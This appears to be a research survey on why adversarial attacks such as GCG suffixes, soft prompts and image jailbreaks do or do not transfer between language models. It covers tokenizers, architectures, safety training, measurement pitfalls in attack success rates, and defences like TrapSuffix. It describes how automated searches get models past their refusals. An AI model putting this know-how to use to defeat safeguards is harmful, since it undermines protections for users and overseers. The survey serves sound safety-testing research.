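# Why tokenization and architecture change which adversarial attacks transfer between language models

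## Tokenizers, model architectures and what it means for an attack to transfer

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer them anyway. Some jailbreaks built against one model also work on others, which researchers call transfer. Transfer matters because many widely used models are closed, meaning outsiders can send them text but cannot inspect them. An attacker or a safety tester can build attacks on an open model and hope they transfer to a closed one. Whether they do depends on what the two models have in common. Models can differ in the program that cuts text into pieces, the network that processes the pieces, the training text and the safety training.

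### From a sentence to a reply

A tokenizer is a fixed program that cuts a string into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that list. In an example from *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018), the phrase "Hello world" becomes "Hell", "o" and "world", with the numbers 13586, 137 and 255. The same vocabulary also allows "H", "ello" and "world" (320, 7363, 255), and the paper lists three more divisions, two of them with six tokens. The network receives a different input for each of the five divisions, although the text a reader sees is the same. A tokenizer normally gives a string only one of the possible divisions, called its canonical tokenization.

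The model then uses each number to look up a row in a learned table. The row is the token's embedding vector, a list of several thousand numbers in a large model. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes the usual design, in which every layer updates each token's vector using that vector and the ones before it. These intermediate vectors are the model's representations of the input. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The software draws one token, perhaps "Hi", appends it to the input and repeats the process until it draws a token that means "stop". Because the draw is usually random, the same prompt can get different replies, and a setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up. In a chat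 model, a template of role markers also surrounds the user's text, labelling it as the user's turn and the continuation as the assistant's.

The token numbers and the table are specific to one model. Token 255 in one vocabulary is unrelated to token 255 in another, so an attack is normally transferred as a string of characters, which the second model's tokenizer splits into its own tokens.

### Three ways to cut up a word

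Most tokenizers split text into units that are between letters and whole words in size, and three algorithms dominate. Suppose a small training text contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times, and the tokenizer then processes a new word, "bugs".

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began as a compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to text for translation. BPE starts from single characters, counts neighbouring pairs and merges the most frequent pair into a new token, repeating until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Hugging Face's tutorial *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* works through the tiny text above. The pair "u" and "g" occurs 20 times, so BPE merges it into "ug" first, then forms "un" (16 times) and "hug" (15 times). To segment a new word, the tokenizer splits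 it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. With these three merges, "bugs" becomes b / ug / s.

WordPiece, the algorithm behind Google's BERT model, also builds its vocabulary by merging smaller pieces, but it divides a pair's count by the product of the counts of its two parts. This favours pairs whose parts seldom occur separately. For example, "g" and "s" score 5/(20 × 5), or 1/20, so they are merged before "u" and "g", which score 20/(36 × 20), or 1/36. Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* presents this rule as a best guess because Google never released the training code. The segmentation step is better documented. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the tokenizer takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then does the same with the remainder. After the merges "gs", "hu" and "hug",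 it splits "bugs" into b / u / gs.

Kudo's Unigram method starts training with a large set of candidate pieces and repeatedly discards those whose removal lowers the probability of the training text least. The probability of a segmentation is the product of its pieces' probabilities, and the tokenizer picks the most probable segmentation. In the starting vocabulary of Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization*, the counts of all pieces add up to 210, and b / ugs and bu / gs tie as segmentations of "bugs", each with probability (4/210) × (5/210), or about 0.00045. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* prunes a similar vocabulary in one round, dropping "bu" and "gs" but keeping "ugs", so of these two segmentations only b / ugs remains possible.

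Recent chat models differ less in their tokenization algorithm than in their vocabulary. Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 all use BPE, according to Hugging Face, while models such as T5 use Unigram and the BERT family uses WordPiece. But Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization*, counted 32,000 vocabulary entries for Mixtral, 128,257 for Llama 3 and 151,646 for Qwen1.5. Two BPE tokenizers with different merge lists may well split common words the same way but split an unusual string differently. Byte-level BPE starts from the 256 possible byte values instead of from letters, so it can encode any string. An attack string therefore always reaches a target model that uses byte-level BPE, though perhaps split into different tokens.

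Where a tokenizer splits text can affect a model's answers even when the text is harmless. Wang and colleagues removed the space from "moves table" and got the tokens "move" and "stable". Leading models gave wrong answers to simple questions about sentences altered in this way. The missing space also makes the text harder to read, so tokenization may not explain all of the errors.

### Attention and state-space models

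Most language models are transformers, and their central operation is attention. For each token, an attention layer compares the current token's vector with those of all earlier tokens, turns the comparisons into weights and adds a weighted sum of information from the earlier positions. Token 500 can therefore use information directly from token 3, but the memory required grows with the text. A state-space model instead carries a state of fixed size from token to token, and earlier text affects later text only through that state. In Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, the layer multiplies the old state by one set of coefficients at every step, adds the current token's vector multiplied by another set, and computes its output from the result. The coefficients depend on the current token, so the layer can preserve some information and let other information fade.

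Some attacks may therefore not transfer from transformers to Mamba. If a string works on a transformer because later tokens put heavy attention weight on it, it would have to work through a different mechanism in Mamba, which has no attention. Models with different architectures can still share a tokenizer. The original Mamba models use the tokenizer of GPT-NeoX, a transformer, and pairs like this let researchers vary the network while holding the segmentation constant.

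### Safety training and the attacks on it

A language model trained only on raw text will continue a harmful request as readily as any other text. Developers then train it on dialogues. Fine-tuned models learn to be safe only by imitating example answers, including refusals. Preference-optimized models learn from ranked answers, through methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO). Many models are trained in both ways. Among other changes inside the network, this training produces a "refusal direction" that separates average activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones.

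*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) defines the attacker's task as a search for a sequence of tokens that gets the model to give a reply that a judge says fulfils a given harmful goal. Many of these sequences are readable. People wrap the request in fiction, assign the model a persona, argue with it or translate the request into a language that is rare in the training data, and other language models can automate much of this rewriting. An adversarial suffix is a short, often unreadable string that the attacker finds by automated search and adds to the request.

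Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from 2023, is the standard search of the second sort. It looks for a suffix that maximizes the probability that the model's reply opens with a phrase of agreement, on the theory that a model that starts to comply will continue. GCG uses the model's gradients, which measure how small changes in the input would change that probability, to pick candidate token replacements in the suffix. It tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. Chao and colleagues ran it for 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or about 256,000 evaluations per suffix. The objective depends on one model's weights and one tokenizer's tokens, so it doesn't reward success on other models unless the search adds up scores from an ensemble of source models. Andy Zou and colleagues, who introduced GCG, nevertheless reported suffixes that worked on many models, including closed ones.

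Chao and colleagues protected Vicuna, an open chat model, with a filter that blocks text to which another model assigns low probability. The filter cut the success rate of GCG, which produces unreadable text, from 80% to 3%. The success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in ordinary prose, stayed at 69%.

The two kinds also tend to need different access. GCG needs the model's weights to compute gradients, so a GCG suffix for a closed target has to come from another model. A hand-written prompt needs only a text box. Some closed services have also revealed token probabilities, which are enough for certain searches.

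### How researchers measure transfer

An attack is built on one model, the source, and then tried on a different model, the target. Angell and colleagues call a jailbreak transferable when success on the source implies success on the target. A low success rate on the target does not by itself show that transfer failed, because some targets resist the method whichever model the attack is built on. In Chao and colleagues' tests, GCG suffixes built on Vicuna succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 4% of requests to GPT-4, but GCG aimed directly at Llama 2 succeeded on only 3%.

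The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful requests in a test set for which the attack gets an acceptable answer. If it gets one for 17 of 50 requests, the ASR is 34%. ΔASR is the ASR minus the percentage of requests that succeed with no attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for GCG on three open models. It uses two judges. One counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and the other is a language model that scores how specific and convincing the answer is.

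| Target model | Judge | No attack | GCG | ΔASR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Refusal phrases | 0% | 34% | 34 |
| Vicuna 7B | Refusal phrases | 30% | 90% | 60 |
| Qwen3 8B | Refusal phrases | 8% | 74% | 66 |
| Llama 2 7B | Content of answer | 0% | 18% | 18 |
| Vicuna 7B | Content of answer | 24% | 34% | 10 |
| Qwen3 8B | Content of answer | 0% | 28% | 28 |

Vicuna is the most vulnerable of the three models by the content judge's plain ASR but the least vulnerable by ΔASR, because it answered 12 of the 50 requests without any attack. The gaps amount to only a handful of requests, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that they are statistically significant. Still, the example shows how a weakly trained target can be mistaken for one to which attacks transfer well.

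The choice of judge can affect an attack's measured success rate more than anything else. Translation into rare languages scored 96.0% with the refusal-phrase judge and 2.7% with the content judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's replies to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 replies, and agreement ranged from 56.0%, for phrase matching, to 90.7%.

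Even an accurate judge can distort a comparison between models, and every transfer study involves at least two. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected ASR as the judge's hit rate times the true success rate, plus its false-alarm rate times the true failure rate. Suppose the true success rate is 50% on each of two models. If the judge catches 90% of real successes on one model and wrongly flags 30% of failures, the measured ASR is 60%. If those rates are 76% and 16% on the other model, the measured ASR is 46%, even though the judge is 80% accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that unreadable suffixes make this worse, since the suffixes may produce confused replies that judges mistake for compliance.

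ASR also depends on the number of tries. If each reply to a request has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in K replies is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01, this is 1% for one reply, about 60% for 90 and 98% for 392. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examine, in which one method had an ASR of 89% with 392 replies per request to choose from, while GCG had 31% with one. Repeated tries can raise the success rate even without an attack. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 unaltered requests 100 times each, the share with at least one success rose from zero to 50% according to the content judge, or 42% according to their informal reading. A fair ΔASR therefore needs a baseline with as many tries as the attack had.

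Angell and colleagues measure a jailbreak's strength separately from its success. They draw ten replies to each prompt and have a judge score every reply from 0 to 1. The jailbreak's strength is the mean of the ten scores, and it succeeds if the best score is at least 0.5. A prompt whose ten replies all score 0.4 is therefore much stronger than one with nine replies at 0 and one at 0.9, with a mean of 0.4 against 0.09, but only the second counts as a success. They measure strength on the source model and success on the target, so a jailbreak "transfers" in their data if at least one of the target's ten replies scores 0.5 or higher. A prompt with a 10% chance of reaching that score on each reply would pass this test about 65% of the time, but would be recorded as a failure 90% of the time in a study that drew only one reply.

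## What theory predicts about which attacks should transfer

Researchers have proposed four main explanations of why an attack developed on one model works or fails on another. Models trained on similar data may learn the same exploitable patterns. Different models may develop similar internal representations. An attack may depend on how one tokenizer splits it. The target's safety training may be weaker or stronger than the source's. More than one of these can be true, since similar data could well produce similar representations, but each leads to different expectations about which attacks will transfer.

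| Explanation | Transfer should be frequent when | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data and features | the models learned from similar data, whatever their architecture | models with the same training data that rarely share attacks |
| Shared representations | the models' internal vectors are similar | frequent transfer between models with dissimilar vectors |
| Tokenizer artifacts | both tokenizers split the attack string the same way | suffixes that work equally well after a different split |
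| Safety training | the target has weak safety training, whichever source the attack comes from | success rates on one target that vary widely with the source |

### Features that different models learn from the same data

The first explanation comes from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, such as a photograph of a dog that looks normal to people but that the network labels a cat. These images often fool networks other than the one they were built on. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute this to the data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to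 indicate the right class. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each input. For example, a faint texture that predicts the class well is useful, but it is not robust if a tiny change can reverse it.

To show that such features exist, they took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They relabelled each image with that class and trained a new network on the altered images. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing. The small alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

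Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on a similar set of mislabelled images, built with a ResNet-50 network. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. The sample is small, but the result suggests that architecture affects transfer through the features a network learns. Some attacks exploit no such features. Preetum Nakkiran designed image changes that do not transfer, and a network trained on images altered this way did not learn to classify normal images. The success rate on the source model is therefore not enough to tell which kind of attack a search has found. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird (2021)* argues that non-robust features rest on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, which would make the two classes less distinct.

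Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how much two models' weaknesses overlap. For each image of a handwritten digit, they looked for changes in mutually perpendicular directions that fooled the source model. For one pair of simple networks, they found about 44 such changes per image, and about 25 of these also fooled the target model. For a pair of convolutional networks, they found about 15 per image, and about 2 of these also fooled the target.

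The same paper gives a counterexample in which attacks stop transferring. A linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pixels, both learned to tell 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. Tramèr and colleagues then changed two central pixels in every image, giving them opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. The product of the two pixels now identified the digit perfectly, but only the quadratic model could use it. Small changes still fooled each model, but attacks no longer transferred between them. Both models had the same training data, so the difference came from what each could learn from it. If transformers and Mamba rely on different cues in the same text, attacks might fail to transfer between them for the same reason.

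Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much of an attack carries over. The gradient of a model's loss, or error, points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. An attacker who may change the input by a distance ε moves it along the source model's gradient. To a first approximation, the target's loss then rises by

ε × (length of the target's gradient) × cos θ,

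where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the gradients are 60° apart, the transferred attack does half as much damage as one aimed directly at the target. The gradient's length depends on the target alone and the angle on the pair. In tests on handwritten digits and Android malware, better-aligned gradients did go with better transfer. Simpler source models also produced more transferable attacks on average, because their loss varied less from one training sample to another.

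The formula applies only loosely to text, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a token entirely. If two language models have different vocabularies, their gradients measure the effects of different tokens, so the angle between them is undefined.

### Images that jailbreak only one model

Gradient-based attacks had thus transferred between image classifiers, and GCG's inventors had reported the same for text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks also transfer between models that take both images and text. In the models they studied, a vision encoder turns an image into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts these into vectors that a language model can process alongside the user's text. They searched for images that would make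 such a model answer harmful requests.

The study covered more than 40 models. Every image worked on the model it was built for, but across 30 source models none worked on any other, even when the two shared a vision encoder or a language model. Images built against eight models at once worked on all eight but on no others. Images transferred only between near copies. When two models started from identical components and one had some extra training data, an image built on one raised the other's score from a judge of harmful, helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source. Further training weakened the effect. An image built on a model after one pass through its training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, not far above the 30% that the model scored without an attack. Images built against eight near copies got almost the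 maximum score on a ninth, but nothing transferred if the ninth model's projector had first been trained separately.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that images may give the attacker too much freedom for attacks to transfer. They roughly estimated that there are at most 10^100 possible suffixes of 20 tokens, but about 10^2,000,000 possible images of 512 by 512 pixels. With so many images to search, an attacker can find one that works on a particular model, or a particular set of eight, without exploiting anything that other models share.

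### Changing the input and changing the representation

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They distinguish attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal representation. They argue that an image given to a vision-language model affects the language model inside it much as a direct change to the language model's activations would.

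Their argument starts with a network that turns an input x into a vector φ(x) of H numbers, and then into one output through a weighted sum, f(x) = w·φ(x). A second network has the same representations transformed by a matrix Q, with weights that compensate:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw.

The matrices cancel, so the second network's output is (Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x). The two networks compute the same function with different internal vectors. If an attacker changes the input from x to x + δ, both outputs change by the same amount, so the attack transfers perfectly.

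Suppose the attacker instead adds δ to the representation. The first network's output changes by w·δ. The second network's output changes by (Qᵀw)·δ, which equals w·(Qδ), so the attack transfers in full only if

w·(Qδ) = w·δ.

Gupta and colleagues give the condition Qᵀw = w, which must hold for every possible δ to transfer. A particular δ can transfer without it. In two dimensions, suppose w and δ are both (1, 0), so the attack changes the first output by 1. If Q rotates vectors by 60°, the second output changes by 0.5. A 90° rotation leaves the second output unchanged, and a 180° rotation changes it by −1, the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

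Real models have far more than two dimensions, and there a random rotation destroys almost all of the effect. The strongest attack of a given length points along w. The fraction of its effect that reaches the second network is

R = w·(Qw) / |w|²,

which is the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated copy. A random rotation turns w in a uniformly random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. Positive and negative values are equally likely, which makes the mean 0. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1, and each has the same average, so the average of R², and with it the variance of R, is 1/H.

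For H = 4096, a common width for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average of |R| is √(2/(πH)), or about 0.012. This means that typically only about 1% of the effect carries over, and half the time that remainder pushes the output the wrong way. The probability that |R| is at least t is no more than 2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). For t = 0.1, that is less than 3 in a billion.

R is the cosine that Demontis and colleagues derived, computed inside the network instead of at the input. The two networks have identical gradients with respect to x, so the cosine at the input is 1. Their gradients with respect to the representation are w and Qᵀw, which are nearly perpendicular when Q is a random rotation.

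The result for inputs is less informative than the result for representations because it assumes that the two networks give the same output for every input. Under that assumption, every jailbreak would transfer between two language models by definition. Real models respond somewhat similarly to ordinary text because they have trained on a lot of it, but nothing in their training makes them respond similarly to gibberish. The proof shows that text attacks can transfer, but not how often they do.

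### Tests on image and language models

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds, each to about 95% accuracy. Using one to seven of them as sources, they searched for a single change that would make the source networks misclassify 20 images of one class as another. Changes to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the other classifiers. Changes to the networks' internal vectors worked on the sources but rarely on the others. They occasionally transferred at the first layer, where the networks may not have diverged much. Adding source models did not help. But the permitted pixel changes were larger than is usual in this research, and might have added visible traces of the target class that any good classifier would recognize.

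The study attacked language models with soft prompts, each a list of 80 vectors that the attacker adjusts freely and places before the embeddings of the request. The vectors need not match any real tokens. A soft prompt fits only models whose embedding vectors have the same length, so the eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models in the test formed three groups, with widths of 2048, 4096 and 5120. Five separate attacks on each model varied greatly in strength, but even the strong ones had almost no effect on other models in the group. Re-tokenization cannot explain this failure to transfer, because a soft prompt never passes through a tokenizer. The study compares these results with earlier GCG results on older closed models, but it did not run a text attack on the same eight models.

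Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 models. Many soft prompts built on one of these models were just as successful on the others.

They then returned to vision-language models, this time attacking them with text alone. They ran GCG against two models at a time from a set of 16 and tried each suffix on the other 14. A single suffix could succeed on anywhere from 0% to 100% of requests, depending on the target. Suffixes tended to do better on targets built from the same family of language model as the sources, while the vision encoder made little difference. This shows that text attacks can transfer between vision-language models, where image attacks had failed to. The reason is less clear, because models in the same family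 tend to share a tokenizer, training data, representations and safety training, and each of these would predict the same pattern.

A last experiment suggests that the projector keeps image attacks from transferring. When Gupta and colleagues optimized the projector's output vectors against the language model alone, the attacks transferred. This fits the earlier finding that training the projector separately blocked transfer between otherwise identical models. The experiment does not refute the idea that images offer too much freedom. A soft prompt also offers enormous freedom and transferred between near copies, but even an attack fitted to one model's peculiarities should work on a near copy.

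### Are real models rotated copies of each other?

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a random rotation. They compared models on 100 text samples using two measures. The first, the average cosine between two models' vectors for the same text, was below 0.05 for independently developed models and above 0.9 for the fine-tuned Llama copies. The second, called CKA, measures whether texts that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. A rotation preserves these similarities, so a randomly rotated copy would have a cosine near 0 and a CKA of 1. Independently developed pairs had CKA scores from about 0.4 to 0.99, so some pairs closely resemble rotated copies, while others differ by more than a rotation. The high scores may be inflated, because the published formula omits the usual step of subtracting the average vector, and anything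 that all the texts have in common then raises the score.

The second explanation is that jailbreaks exploit representations that models share rather than quirks of individual models, as Angell and colleagues argue in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations (2025)*. If two models were rotated copies of each other, a text attack would transfer however different their raw vectors looked, but a soft prompt would transfer only if the vectors themselves lined up. Measures like CKA, which ignore rotation, should therefore predict how well text jailbreaks transfer, while plain cosine similarity should predict how well direct changes to activations transfer.

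Some researchers expect models' representations to converge as models grow, an idea known as the Platonic representation hypothesis. Gupta and colleagues suggest that direct attacks on representations might then transfer widely. But the hypothesis is about which inputs models treat as similar, and two models could agree completely on that even if their representations were rotated relative to each other. An attacker would have to work out the rotation first. In the simple model above, knowing the rotation would be enough, because adding Q⁻¹δ to the second network's representation has exactly the same effect as adding δ to the first network's.

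One proposal for why different models have the same weak points in their representations starts from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and activating one partly activates others. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition (2025)*, correlations in the data determine which features overlap, and the overlaps determine which attacks work and transfer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition (2025)* compares two models and reports about twice as much overlap in the one that was easier to attack. This account would combine the first two explanations, because similar data would produce similar overlaps. It remains a hypothesis for chat models, and the first paper describes superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

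In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023), Subhash, Bialas and colleagues proposed an early geometric account for text, in which a string found by automated search acts like a vector in the region where the model represents the sort of text the attacker wants. In GPT-2, such strings lay closer to that text than to most unrelated sentences. One string built for GPT-2 also worked unchanged on OPT-350M, but OPT uses GPT-2's tokenizer, so the tokenizer explanation fits this example just as well.

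### Where tokenizers and safety training come in

In the proof by Gupta and colleagues, both networks receive the same input x, but language models with different tokenizers do not. An attack could still transfer if both models had learned to respond to the text in the same way however it was split. Different tokenizers should change the models' responses more for unreadable suffixes than for ordinary prose, which both models have seen often in training. The tokenizer explanation therefore predicts that changing tokenizers will reduce transfer more for search-built suffixes than for readable jailbreaks. It also predicts that a suffix will transfer better between a transformer and a Mamba model with the same tokenizer than between otherwise similar transformers with different ones. None of the tests by Gupta and colleagues varies the tokenizer alone.

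Safety training could affect transfer in at least two ways. It could make a model less sensitive to attacks in general, which in the formula of Demontis and colleagues would mean a smaller gradient. A well-trained target would then resist attacks from every source, and transfer could be lopsided, with attacks on model A working on model B but not the reverse. Safety training could also move the boundary between the requests a model answers and those it refuses, and transfer would then depend on how far the boundary moves. Tramèr and colleagues measured something similar in digit classifiers by comparing an ordinary network with one trained on adversarial examples as a defence. Crossing the ordinary network's boundary took an average change of 1.64. The defended network's boundary lay 0.63 away from that boundary, compared with 0.32 for another undefended network. A change of about 2.3 would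 therefore typically cross both the ordinary and the defended boundaries, which is within the attacker's limit of 5.

There is less direct evidence on safety training. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, image jailbreaks took fewer than 500 steps to build whether or not the underlying language model had received safety training, and they failed to transfer either way. But converting a language model into a vision-language model can accidentally undo its safety training, so the two groups may have differed less than they appear to.

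## What happened when attacks built on one model were tried on others

In most transfer experiments, researchers build attacks on one or a few models and try them on many others. The targets usually differ from the source in tokenizer, architecture, training data and safety training at once, so researchers can rarely tell from success rates alone why an attack transferred. A few pairs of models differ in only one or two of these ways, which makes them the most useful for telling the explanations apart.

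### The first reports of wide transfer

The belief that automatically found suffixes work on almost any model goes back to Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), who introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They searched for single suffixes that would work for 25 harmful requests on several models at once. They built two suffixes on Vicuna 7B and 13B, and a third on those two models plus Guanaco 7B and 13B. All four models are fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA and share its tokenizer. They then tested the suffixes on five closed models with 388 other requests.

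| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Readable instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

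In the last row, a request counts as a success if any of four suffixes worked: the original three or one made by joining them. For PaLM 2, the researchers also drew eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful, so its 66.0% success rate allows up to 32 tries per request. A single suffix worked much less often. Still, the closed models rarely answered without a suffix, so the attack caused most of the successes. The suffixes also transferred to models that split them into different tokens, so transfer does not require a shared tokenizer.

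The table also shows that adding the Guanaco models to the ensemble raised success on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but did not help on GPT-4, and that almost nothing worked on Claude 2. During a 500-step search, success on closed models rose in the first half and then fell, although the suffix was still getting slightly better at its task on the source models. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign that the later steps overfit the suffix to peculiarities of the source models. They also suspected that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

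Their abstract nevertheless called the prompts "highly transferable", and many researchers came to regard transfer as a general property of such suffixes.

### Thirteen open models

In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested that belief on 13 open models. Six were preference-optimized: two Llama 2 chat, two Gemma and two Starling models. The other seven (two Vicunas, two Guanacos, Koala, MPT and OpenChat) had not received this kind of safety training.

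The researchers began with three of the ensembles that Zou and colleagues had used: Vicuna 7B alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. For each ensemble, they built three suffixes on 25 harmful requests, with each search limited to 24 hours. They chose the requests from a curated set because the original contained many near-duplicates. They then tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests, which should favour the attack. Llama Guard, a classifier, judged the replies, and they reported the change in attack success rate (ΔASR).

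On all six preference-optimized models, the mean change in attack success rate (ΔASR) was close to zero for every ensemble. Results on the other models were mixed. Suffixes built only on Vicuna transferred to Guanaco 7B and Koala, and two of the three ensembles had some success on MPT. Transfer to OpenChat failed, as did some attempts on the Guanacos. Meade and colleagues found the same pattern with two other attacks, BEAST and AutoDAN, built on Vicuna.

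Suffixes were also built on the preference-optimized models, using six single models and three pairs, because a strongly trained source might produce better suffixes. None of these nine sources produced suffixes that transferred consistently to other models. Both models in a pair had to come from the same family because GCG sums gradients over a shared vocabulary.

Meade and colleagues say their findings do not contradict the 2023 paper, and support this with a partial replication. They went back to 25 randomly chosen requests, 500 search steps, 388 unseen test requests and the original phrase-matching judge, and reported the best of three suffixes for each model. On Guanaco 7B, MPT and the two Vicunas, their results were similar to those of Zou and colleagues. They found no transfer to Llama 2 7B, for which the 2023 paper gives no transfer figures. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5,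 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They conclude that the two papers' results differ mainly because they tested different models.

The main experiment averaged about 1,730 search steps per suffix, and long searches can overfit. Llama 2 7B also resisted suffixes from the replication's 500-step search, so overfitting from long searches probably doesn't explain its resistance.

Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG rarely finds transferable suffixes for preference-optimized models, not that none exist. GPT-3.5 shows that preference optimization does not always protect a model.

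### Same tokenizer, same architecture, different result

Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B have the same tokenizer and basic architecture, and Meta gave them the same kind of safety training. Adversarial suffixes built on either model still failed on the other, which suggests that a shared tokenizer and architecture are not enough for attacks to transfer.

The pair is a weaker test of transfer than it looks, however, because GCG barely worked on the larger model, and a suffix that fails on its own source has no success to transfer. Suffixes built directly on Llama 2 13B had an average ΔASR of 4 points on it, or one request in 25. Of the three suffixes built on both models together, two got no harmful answers from either. Such resistance to direct attacks is not unusual. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that GCG aimed directly at Llama 3 8B succeeded on 5% of requests, compared with 77% for Mistral, and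 attributes the difference to Llama's safety training.

Another experiment by Meade and colleagues gives clearer evidence. They fine-tuned the raw Llama 2 7B model, from which Meta had made its chat model, in three other ways. One version learned to imitate the chat model's replies, another learned from an instruction dataset that included a few hundred safety examples, and the third learned from dialogues that language models had generated under written guidelines. All three versions thus shared their tokenizer, architecture and original training text with Meta's chat model. On several sets of ordinary harmful requests, the three versions were almost as safe as the preference-optimized models.

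After 100 steps of GCG, the attack success rate rose by at least 40 points on each of the three fine-tuned versions but didn't change on Meta's chat model. Suffixes from other models also transferred well to some of the fine-tuned models, including the one trained with added safety examples. Almost nothing transferred to Meta's chat model, even from the best of 21 source ensembles. All four models had the same tokenizer and architecture, so later training must explain these differences.

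Which part of that training matters is less clear. Meta's chat model had preference optimization, but it also had far more safety data and extensive testing by people who tried to break it. To isolate the effect of preference optimization, Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model on one dataset in two ways, by imitating example answers and with DPO. The DPO version was no harder to attack, as GCG succeeded about as quickly and as often on both. These were the only two models in the study that differed just in training method, though the researchers suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for DPO to work properly. "Preference-optimized" may therefore be a rough label for models whose developers invested heavily in safety.

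An even closer pair of models comes from *TrapSuffix*, in which Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) developed a defence against suffix attacks. They chose 100 rare strings as traps and fine-tuned a model so that suffixes containing them would look promising to an automated search but produce harmless answers. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small trainable matrices to some layers. The fine-tuned copy had the same tokenizer and design as the original, and nearly the same weights.

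Du and colleagues made such copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B. Suffixes built on the original models, using an attack designed for transfer, worked well on those models but had a success rate of zero on all three copies. Suffixes built on the copies had limited success on some of the originals and, by the paper's count, none on the copies.

That last result depends on an unusual definition of success. Du and colleagues do not count an attack that gets a harmful answer if its suffix contains a trap string, because a defender could trace it. In their direct tests of the same attack on the copies, 91 suffixes got harmful answers, but none counted because they all contained trap strings. The failure of suffixes from the original models is more convincing, because those models had no training that would steer a search toward the traps, and the paper lists their suffixes as untraceable.

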